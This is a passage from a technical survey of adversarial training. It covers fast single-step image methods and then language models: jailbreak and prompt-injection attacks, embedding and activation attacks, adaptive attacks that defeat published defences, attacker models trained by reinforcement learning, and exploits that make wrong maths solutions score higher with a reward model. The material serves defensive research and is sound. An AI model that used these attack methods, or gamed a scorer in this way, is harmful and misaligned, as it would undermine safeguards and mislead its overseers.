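Training computes $g$ for the attack, and it can get $g'$ by extending the model's backward pass to the pixels. The estimate therefore takes almost no extra computation. It comes too late for the current batch, so SORA applies a running average of the ratio to the next batch, with a small constant in place of $\alpha$ in the numerator. It limits $\alpha^*$ to twice the allowed change and gives each pixel a random step between zero and $\alpha^*$. Like N-FGSM, it can train on inputs outside the box.

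The cosine similarity between $g$ and $g'$ also provides an early warning. In one run, it began to fall about 50 batches before the model's accuracies under single-step and PGD attacks visibly separated.

**Resetting the weights.** Pan's method lets the collapse begin and then reverses it. After each epoch, it measures accuracy under ten-step PGD on 1,000 held-out images. If accuracy is more than 8 points below its best level, the method replaces the weights with their running average. Pan does not count the check as extra computation because the other methods in the comparison also run it to choose which weights to save. The check still takes 10,000 pairs of forward and backward passes per epoch, about a tenth of what basic single-step training uses.

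Resets did not fix plain single-step training, because the average eventually drifted too. Pan combines resets with penalties for differences between the model's outputs on original and altered images. On CIFAR-10, two of four such runs collapsed without resets and none of four collapsed with them, though Pan acknowledges that the latter result is consistent with a collapse rate as high as 53%. The timing of resets also matters. With a threshold of 10 points instead of 8, one run reset an epoch later and finished with 7.9% accuracy under AutoAttack instead of 50.6%.

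### Cost and robustness side by side

Pan and Yao compared more than twenty training methods, running each three times for 100 epochs with the same networks and settings. The table shows average training times and robust accuracies for some of them. "PGD-50" is a 50-step attack.

| Training | CIFAR-10, minutes | PGD-50 | AutoAttack | Tiny ImageNet, minutes | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
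| PGD | 117 | 54.2% | 50.5% | 476 | 19.8% |
| Single step, no random start | 33 | 42.5% | 37.3% | 135 | 14.9% |
| Single step, random start | 32 | 48.3% | 43.1% | 135 | 16.3% |
| Larger noise (N-FGSM) | 32 | 53.1% | 47.8% | 136 | 18.8% |
| Free training | 33 | 48.8% | 44.3% | 138 | 13.5% |
| Gradient alignment | 94 | 52.9% | 48.0% | 599 | 17.9% |
| Stored perturbations (FGSM-PGI) | 44 | 55.8% | 49.9% | 187 | 19.6% |
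| Several points along the step (SSAT) | 35 | 51.5% | 38.3% | 158 | 11.9% |
| Linearity penalty (ELLE) | 49 | 47.2% | 32.5% | 321 | 18.8% |

Training with stored perturbations came within 0.6 points of PGD training under AutoAttack and took well under half the time. Larger noise offered the best trade-off when memory was limited. Gradient alignment gained almost nothing over larger noise on CIFAR-10, and on Tiny ImageNet it took longer than PGD. Training without random starts scored higher than a fully collapsed model would, because Pan and Yao saved each model at its best epoch.

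They conclude that good single-step methods can match or surpass PGD training. This holds against PGD training without weight averaging, which scored only 44.3% on CIFAR-10, but every fast method used averaging. The PGD row in the table includes averaging, and no fast method in their comparison beat it under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100. One beat it by 0.1 points on Tiny ImageNet.

PGD-50 is too weak to rank these methods. It puts stored perturbations ahead of PGD training and overstates SSAT's accuracy by 13 points relative to AutoAttack. ELLE's accuracy under AutoAttack had a standard deviation of 25 points across runs, which could come from two runs at about 47% and one that collapsed to about 3%. PGD-50's average and spread would fit a score of about 37% for the collapsed run, which would hide most of the collapse.

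### Changing the loss instead of the search

You and Lee keep the cheap attack but train on an upper bound on the loss at the input it finds. If $f(x)$ stands for the model's logits, the curvature of cross-entropy with respect to them never exceeds 1/2. This gives

$$L(f(x+\delta)) \le L(f(x)) + (f(x+\delta) - f(x)) \cdot \nabla_f L(f(x)) + \tfrac{1}{4}\lVert f(x+\delta) - f(x) \rVert^2 .$$

Suppose the logits for the correct and wrong labels are 2 and 0 on the original image, and 0.5 and 1 on the altered one. The loss on the altered image is 0.97, and the bound is 0.13 + 0.30 + 0.81 = 1.24. Minimising the bound also discourages large changes in the logits. But the bound applies only to the perturbation $\delta$ that the attack found. It is not a certificate, because another input in the box can have a higher loss.

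The bound raised N-FGSM's accuracy under AutoAttack by 1.8 points but lowered the accuracy of single-step training with random starts from 43.3% to 38.5%. You and Lee suspect that the bound smooths the loss around poorly chosen perturbations. With FGSM-UAP, it added 0.9 points under ten runs of 50-step PGD but only 0.01 under AutoAttack, the stronger test.

The next table compares these recent methods with their nearest alternatives. The set-ups differ, so only figures in the same row are comparable. PathMNIST contains small medical images, and ImageNet-100 is a subset of ImageNet.

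| Method and images | Attack steps per update | Training time | AutoAttack | Alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic bound with N-FGSM, CIFAR-10 | 1 | 0.70 hours | 47.0% | N-FGSM alone: 45.2%, 0.58 hours |
| Quadratic bound with PGD, CIFAR-10 | 10 | 2.64 hours | 49.9% | PGD alone: 48.3%, 2.34 hours |
| Weight resets, CIFAR-10 | 1 | 1.05 hours | 50.5% | PGD with averaging: 50.5%, about 2 hours |
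| SORA, PathMNIST | 1 | similar to N-FGSM | 35.5% | N-FGSM: 1.9% |
| SORA, ImageNet-100 | 1 | similar to N-FGSM | 18.6% | N-FGSM: 15.5% |
| MemLoss, CIFAR-10 | 10 | slightly above TRADES | 49.8% | TRADES: 48.8% |

SORA's advantage is largest where other fast methods collapse. On CIFAR-10 its step size stayed at the maximum for nearly all of training, so it hardly adapted. Teymourian and colleagues measured each part's contribution by training reduced versions on PathMNIST and testing them with ten-step PGD alone. Without the adaptive step size, accuracy fell from 45.6% to 17.2%. A drop that large is probably real, but the complete method's 45.6% is 10 points above its accuracy under AutoAttack, so smaller differences between the versions may disappear under a stronger attack.

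MemLoss's one-point gain is less secure, because Mahdi and colleagues used the test images to choose which version of each model to keep.

### A persistent adversary for model parameters

Researchers also use adversarial search to study how language models work internally. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) splits the weights of a small model into simple pieces, about 10,000 of which ended up in use. On average, the model needs about 205 of these at each position in a text. Removing any combination of the others, wholly or partly, should leave its output almost unchanged.

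Even if each unneeded piece could only be present or absent, there would be about $10^{2940}$ combinations per position. Training therefore tests random combinations and some chosen by gradient ascent to change the output as much as possible.

A persistent adversary can spread such a search over many updates. It improves its current choice of what to remove by a step or so at each update and carries that choice over to the next batch, much as Nugent and Deng's searchers keep their regions of hard scenes. As with stored image perturbations, the choice lags behind the latest update.

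The finished decomposition performed much worse under longer attacks. Divergence here measures how far the output probabilities move from the original model's, with zero meaning no change.

| Attack steps in testing | Divergence |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

Bushnaq and colleagues call the decomposition somewhat robust to attacks of about 20 steps and clearly not robust to attacks of 160 or more, though they argue that complete robustness would not be desirable. The 20-step attack found only 2% of the divergence that the 320-step attack found, and the divergence was still increasing when the test stopped.

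## Worst-case search in training language models

Every part of the min-max objective is harder to compute for language models that write free text. Developers want such a model to refuse dangerous requests however a user words them, and to ignore prompt injections, which are instructions an attacker places in material the model reads, such as an email or a web page. The perturbation set therefore includes almost anything an attacker could write.

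Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about $10^{90}$ ways to add 20 tokens to a prompt, so even a partial search takes a lot of computation. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues note in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) that one common method runs for 500 steps and tests 512 candidates at each. That is 256,000 forward passes for one prompt, compared with about 20 passes for ten-step PGD on a photograph.

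### Sampled answers and unreliable judges

A language model usually samples its answers, so the same prompt may produce a refusal on one run and a harmful answer on the next. If $h(a)$ is 1 for a harmful answer $a$ and 0 for any other, the adversary's problem is

$$\max_{x' \in S(x)} \; \mathbb{E}_{a \sim f_\theta(\cdot \mid x')}\,[h(a)].$$

A single test of a prompt that produces a harmful answer on 1% of runs will miss the problem 99% of the time.

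Trainers often avoid sampling by choosing one harmful response $\hat y$ in advance. The attack looks for an altered prompt $x'$ that makes $\hat y$ more likely, which a single forward pass can measure. Training then lowers

$$-\log f_\theta(y \mid x') + \log f_\theta(\hat y \mid x'),$$

where $y$ is a refusal. This makes the refusal more likely and $\hat y$ less likely. But the attack maximises only the part of this loss that involves $\hat y$, and a model that rarely gives that response may still give other harmful ones.

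Testing real answers requires a judge, usually another language model, to decide which ones are harmful. A search that keeps the highest-scoring answer will also select for the judge's mistakes, much as a search over program rewrites can select for a coding agent's chance failures. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in a thousand, 240 independent tries will produce at least one false success 21% of the time.

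Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *SecPO*, checked 1,024 answers by hand after attacks on several models. A benchmark's official test, which looks for a telltale word, counted 67 failed attacks as successes, often because the word appeared inside a longer one. When they also required nine calls to three judge models to agree, they found no false or missed successes.

### Storing prompts and improving them

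R2D2, a training method from *HarmBench* (2024), saves computation by keeping a pool of adversarial prompts and improving them as training proceeds. *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues, 2024) puts the computation at 2,565 forward and 5 backward passes per attacked example, which is consistent with running five steps of a search that normally runs for 500.

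Every prompt in the pool is real text that an attacker could send. But the pool contains only a tiny part of the perturbation set, and its prompts go out of date as the model changes.

Training on a narrow pool can also teach a model to refuse requests based on irrelevant features. The R2D2 model that Xhonneux and colleagues tested refused harmless requests such as "Tell me a story". The harmful requests in its training data were mostly commands, and the model seems to have learned to refuse that grammatical form.

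### Perturbing word embeddings

Xhonneux and colleagues replaced the search over text with a search over embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside the model. If $E(v_i)$ is the embedding of token $v_i$, the adversary may change a prompt of $n$ tokens to

$$E(v_1) + \delta_1, \; \ldots, \; E(v_n) + \delta_n, \qquad \lVert \delta_i \rVert_2 \le \epsilon.$$

Embeddings can change gradually, so ten gradient steps are enough for an attack. Each example takes 10 forward and 10 backward passes, about 128 times fewer than R2D2. One version of the method needed 299 times fewer passes than R2D2 over all of training.

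This set resembles the real inputs of concern but contains hardly any of them. The limit $\epsilon$ was 5% to 10% of the average embedding's length, so the ball around one token probably contains no other token. The adversary also can't add tokens to the prompt. The highest loss in the set is therefore neither an upper nor a lower bound on the worst-case loss over real prompts. The intervals in A3T enclose every allowed word, so they give an upper bound.

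On Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model, an attack in which another language model revises the prompt succeeded on 16 of 40 harmful requests (40%) after R2D2 training and four (10%) after embedding training. The same fine-tuning without an attack did not make a different model more robust, so the perturbations mattered. A single gradient step gave about as much robustness as ten, but slightly worse general performance.

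Xhonneux and colleagues also found a correlation of 0.99 between a model's loss under embedding attacks and its loss under a token search. The reported p-value of 0.0075 implies that it rests on only four models, all versions of the same 2-billion-parameter model. The result is encouraging, but it is too little evidence to treat one loss as a reliable measure of the other.

Fu and Wang (2026) offer some theoretical support in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*. They proved a bound on how well robustness generalises, which improves as the embedding perturbations used in training get larger. Their proof covers simplified, linear transformers that solve regression problems, so it explains how protection could carry over to text but does not show that it does in a full language model.

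Chen and colleagues found embedding attacks ineffective for training models against prompt injection. *MixAT* (2025) reports that training on a combination of embedding attacks and a limited number of text attacks generalises better than training on either alone.

Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, blame the choice of starting prompts when models do well near their training prompts but fail on simple rewordings. They therefore generate more varied prompts before applying embedding attacks. Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026), in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, instead give more weight to the examples on which the embedding attack does the most damage. This focuses training on the worst cases in the batch, but it can't add a kind of prompt that the data lacks.

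### Perturbing internal activations

Latent adversarial training changes the activations passed between a model's layers. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) ran PGD on these activations at four layers at once, with a separate limit on the size of the change at each layer. They perturbed only the activations at the prompt's token positions, not the response's.

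They hoped that a change to the model's internal representation of a request could stand in for many different wordings. But as with embeddings, the search can train the model against activations that no text would produce, and miss real prompts whose activations fall outside the search's limits.

Their attack was targeted, meaning it was designed to make a particular harmful response more likely. Training with an untargeted version, which only made the desired response less likely, worked about as well against some test attacks and much worse against others.

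Sheshadri and colleagues compared ordinary refusal training on Llama 3 8B with refusal training that added both embedding and activation attacks. Training with the attacks took nine times as many passes. It cut the success rate of a prompt-revising attack from 14.3% to 3.3% and that of a token search from 3.9% to 0.9%, but the model's score on a broad knowledge test fell from 63.9% to 61.3%. These figures don't show how much each kind of added attack contributed. On the older Llama 2 7B, though, using both made the model more robust on average than using embedding attacks alone, for about the same computation.

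R2D2 took over 700 times as many passes as the combined method but only about 36 times as many GPU-hours, so comparing passes greatly overstates the time saved. The success rates may be too high for every method, because Sheshadri and colleagues estimated that in some cases most of the successes found by their automatic judge were false.

### Attack compute, defence compute and model size

In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) measured how much a defender gains by using more compute for training, and an attacker by using more for search. They used Pythia models with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion. In most experiments, they turned these models into classifiers for six tasks, such as detecting spam, so that they didn't need a judge to decide whether an attack had succeeded.

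Larger models were not consistently harder to attack. On film reviews, a token search succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, however, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to attack than one with 124 million.

In each round of adversarial training, Howe and colleagues attacked 200 new examples, added them to a stored pool, and then trained on 1,000 examples drawn from the pool and from unaltered data. On several tasks, the attack's success rate fell from above 90% to below 20% in five rounds, and to below 5% with more rounds. Larger models needed fewer rounds to reach a given robustness but more computation, because each pass through a larger model takes more.

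To compare the two sides, they calculated how much attack computation $C_A$ it took to succeed on 2% of spam examples after a given amount of defence computation $C_D$. On a graph with logarithmic axes the trend was roughly a straight line, which means

$$C_A \propto C_D^{\,s}.$$

The slope $s$ was below 1 for every model size. If it were 0.5, for example, a defender who spent four times as much would force the attacker to spend only twice as much. When both sides double their spending, the attack succeeds more often.

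Even with a slope below 1, attacking can still take more total compute than defending, because the defender trains once, while the attacker must search again for each new input unless an old attack still works. Larger models also shifted the line in the defender's favour. Howe and colleagues suggest that defence could eventually gain the advantage if both model size and adversarial training keep growing, but this extrapolates well beyond their data.

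Their results also depend on the perturbation set. Models trained against text added to the end of a prompt resisted a weaker search over the same kind of text. When the text was added near the end instead, larger models kept most of their robustness and smaller ones kept less. No model reliably resisted text added at the beginning.

### Why fixed attacks mislead

Nasr and colleagues tested 12 defences for language models, most of which were originally reported to have attack success rates near zero. They adapted their attacks to each defence and gave them far more computation. The new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. Human attackers collectively succeeded in every scenario in a selected subset, compared with 69% for automated search.

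One of the defences, Meta-SecAlign, trains a model to ignore simulated prompt injections written to fixed templates. On a benchmark of tasks for AI agents, fixed attacks succeeded against it 2% of the time, while attacks found by adaptive search succeeded 96% of the time. Nasr and colleagues conclude that training on fixed or weak attacks doesn't generalise. They also conclude that only searching for attacks during training has given meaningful robustness, and only against the kinds of attack searched.

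Chen and colleagues used such a search during training. For each of about 19,000 examples, a language model proposed eight injections, the current version of the defended model responded to each, and a judge scored the responses from 1 to 10. The search kept the best injection, used the judge's comments to improve on it, and repeated this for 30 rounds. This took 240 tries per example, or about 4.6 million in all. By running many queries at once, they trained Llama 3.1 8B in 18 hours on 16 H200 processors.

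They also changed the loss. Meta-SecAlign's loss discourages the model from moving far from the undefended model's responses to injected inputs, although those are the responses that need to change. SecPO instead uses the undefended model's responses to the same input without the injection:

$$\pi_{\text{target}}(\cdot \mid x_{\text{injected}}) = \pi_{\text{undefended}}(\cdot \mid x_{\text{clean}}).$$

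The table shows attack success rates on instruction-following tasks. The larger model, Qwen3.6 27B, was trained on the injections already found for Llama, without a new search.

| Attack | Llama 8B, Meta-SecAlign | Llama 8B, SecPO with search | Qwen 27B, Meta-SecAlign | Qwen 27B, SecPO with stored injections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed templates | 1.8% | 1.4% | 2.9% | 1.8% |
| Genetic search, 800 tries | 89.1% | 12.3% | 93.7% | 13.3% |
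| Tree search, 800 tries | 84.6% | 12.2% | 90.1% | 12.5% |
| Trained attacker, 10 tries | 95.1% | 7.0% | 94.0% | 1.8% |

A test with fixed templates would have shown almost no difference between the defences. The three adaptive attacks all differed from the one used in training, so the model had learned to resist more than that one attack.

Both the search and the new loss contributed to the improvement. Search with the old loss reduced attack success rates by a factor of 1.5 to 14.5, depending on the attack, and the new loss reduced them by a further factor of 2.4 to 4.6. For the attack on which search helped least, a factor of 1.5 would leave a success rate of roughly 60%.

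Stored injections worked surprisingly well on the larger model, given that online search had worked much better for film-review classifiers. Perhaps wordings that mislead one language model often mislead another. Chen and colleagues didn't run the full search on the larger model, so their results can't show how much robustness was lost by using stored injections instead.

### Training the attacker as well

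The attacker can also learn during training. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an attacker trained by reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded behaviour more likely. Developers used this attacker to find and fix weaknesses in a web-browsing agent.

In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI trained an attacker and several defenders together. The attacker earns a reward when its final attack works, and the defender earns one for resisting it and completing the original task. The attacker can test drafts on the defender before its final attack. It may edit only a specified part of the input, such as one search result, and gets no reward for an attack that breaks the rules. These rules define the perturbation set.

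Training GPT-Red took about as much computation as the reinforcement-learning stage of OpenAI's recent production models. Wallace and colleagues call it the largest documented safety training run for a language model.

In a smaller experiment, defenders became more robust against a learning attacker than against a fixed one, even when the fixed attacker could also test its drafts. Later versions of the attacker were almost always better than earlier ones at breaking every version of the defender, which is evidence against a cycle in which each side merely undoes its last change.

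With only one defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow group of attacks. Wallace and colleagues reduced this problem by using many defenders with different weaknesses. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) found a similar loss of variety when training attackers and defenders together, and warns that this may limit robustness to new attacks.

Wallace and colleagues then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, a production model from 2026. They trained it on the weaker half of a set of attacks and kept the stronger half for testing. On these and other held-out attacks, GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89%. Training on weaker attacks therefore gave substantial protection against stronger ones, though they don't compare it with training on the stronger half.

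In a separate exercise built on scenarios from a 2025 competition, GPT-Red's attacks on GPT-5.6 succeeded less than 4% of the time. GPT-Red had produced the attacks used to train GPT-5.6, so a different attacker might succeed more often.

### Repairing a reward model

Adversarial training can also strengthen the models that score a language model's work. Shihab and Afrin, who proved the coverage results described earlier, used it to repair Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, a process reward model for mathematics. They counted an edit as an exploit if it made a correct solution wrong but raised its score. The gain is the increase in score. A language model trained on such scores could learn to produce convincing but wrong solutions.

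*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) notes that an earlier study that adversarially trained reward models did not test them against standard attacks. Shihab and Afrin ran a new search after the repair, on problems they had not used for training. They split 107 problems into 53 for finding exploits and 54 for testing.

Their loss keeps the model's scores for clean solutions close to their original values and adds a penalty for each exploit:

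$$\max\big(0,\; S(\text{wrong}) - S(\text{correct}) + 0.10\big),$$

where $S$ is the score. If the correct solution scores 0.80 and the wrong one 0.85, the penalty is 0.15. It disappears once the wrong solution scores at least 0.10 below the correct one.

The repair reduced the share of test problems with an exploit from 0.148 to between 0.037 and 0.074. The largest gain fell from 0.333 to between 0.177 and 0.212, so the worst exploit still had more than half its original effect. The table compares different sources of training examples.

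| Training examples | Runs | Test problems with an exploit, out of 54 | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | – | 8 | 0.021 |
| Diverse exploits | 3 | 2–4 | 0.006–0.009 |
| Exploits from random search | 2 | 2 | 0.004–0.005 |
| Exploits from exhaustive search | 2 | 2 | 0.004–0.005 |
| Strongest exploits only | 2 | 2 | 0.005 |
| Clean solutions only | 2 | 8 | 0.021 |

Shihab and Afrin attribute the benefit to adversarial fine-tuning, not to the diversity of the examples. The table supports their claim about diversity, since the other sources of exploits worked at least as well. But 54 problems are too few to show that any of those sources is better than another.

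The clean-only comparison is less informative than it looks, because clean-only training teaches the model to keep the scores it already gives and so probably had almost nothing to change. A comparison with ordinary wrong solutions would have better tested whether the examples need to come from an attack.

The repaired model ranked correct solutions above corrupted ones more reliably, but its scores became less accurate estimates of the probability that a solution was correct. All 20 exploits in the diverse training set came from one family that raised the average score by adding plausible checking steps, so diversity had little chance to help. It is unknown whether the repair would work against other kinds of exploit.
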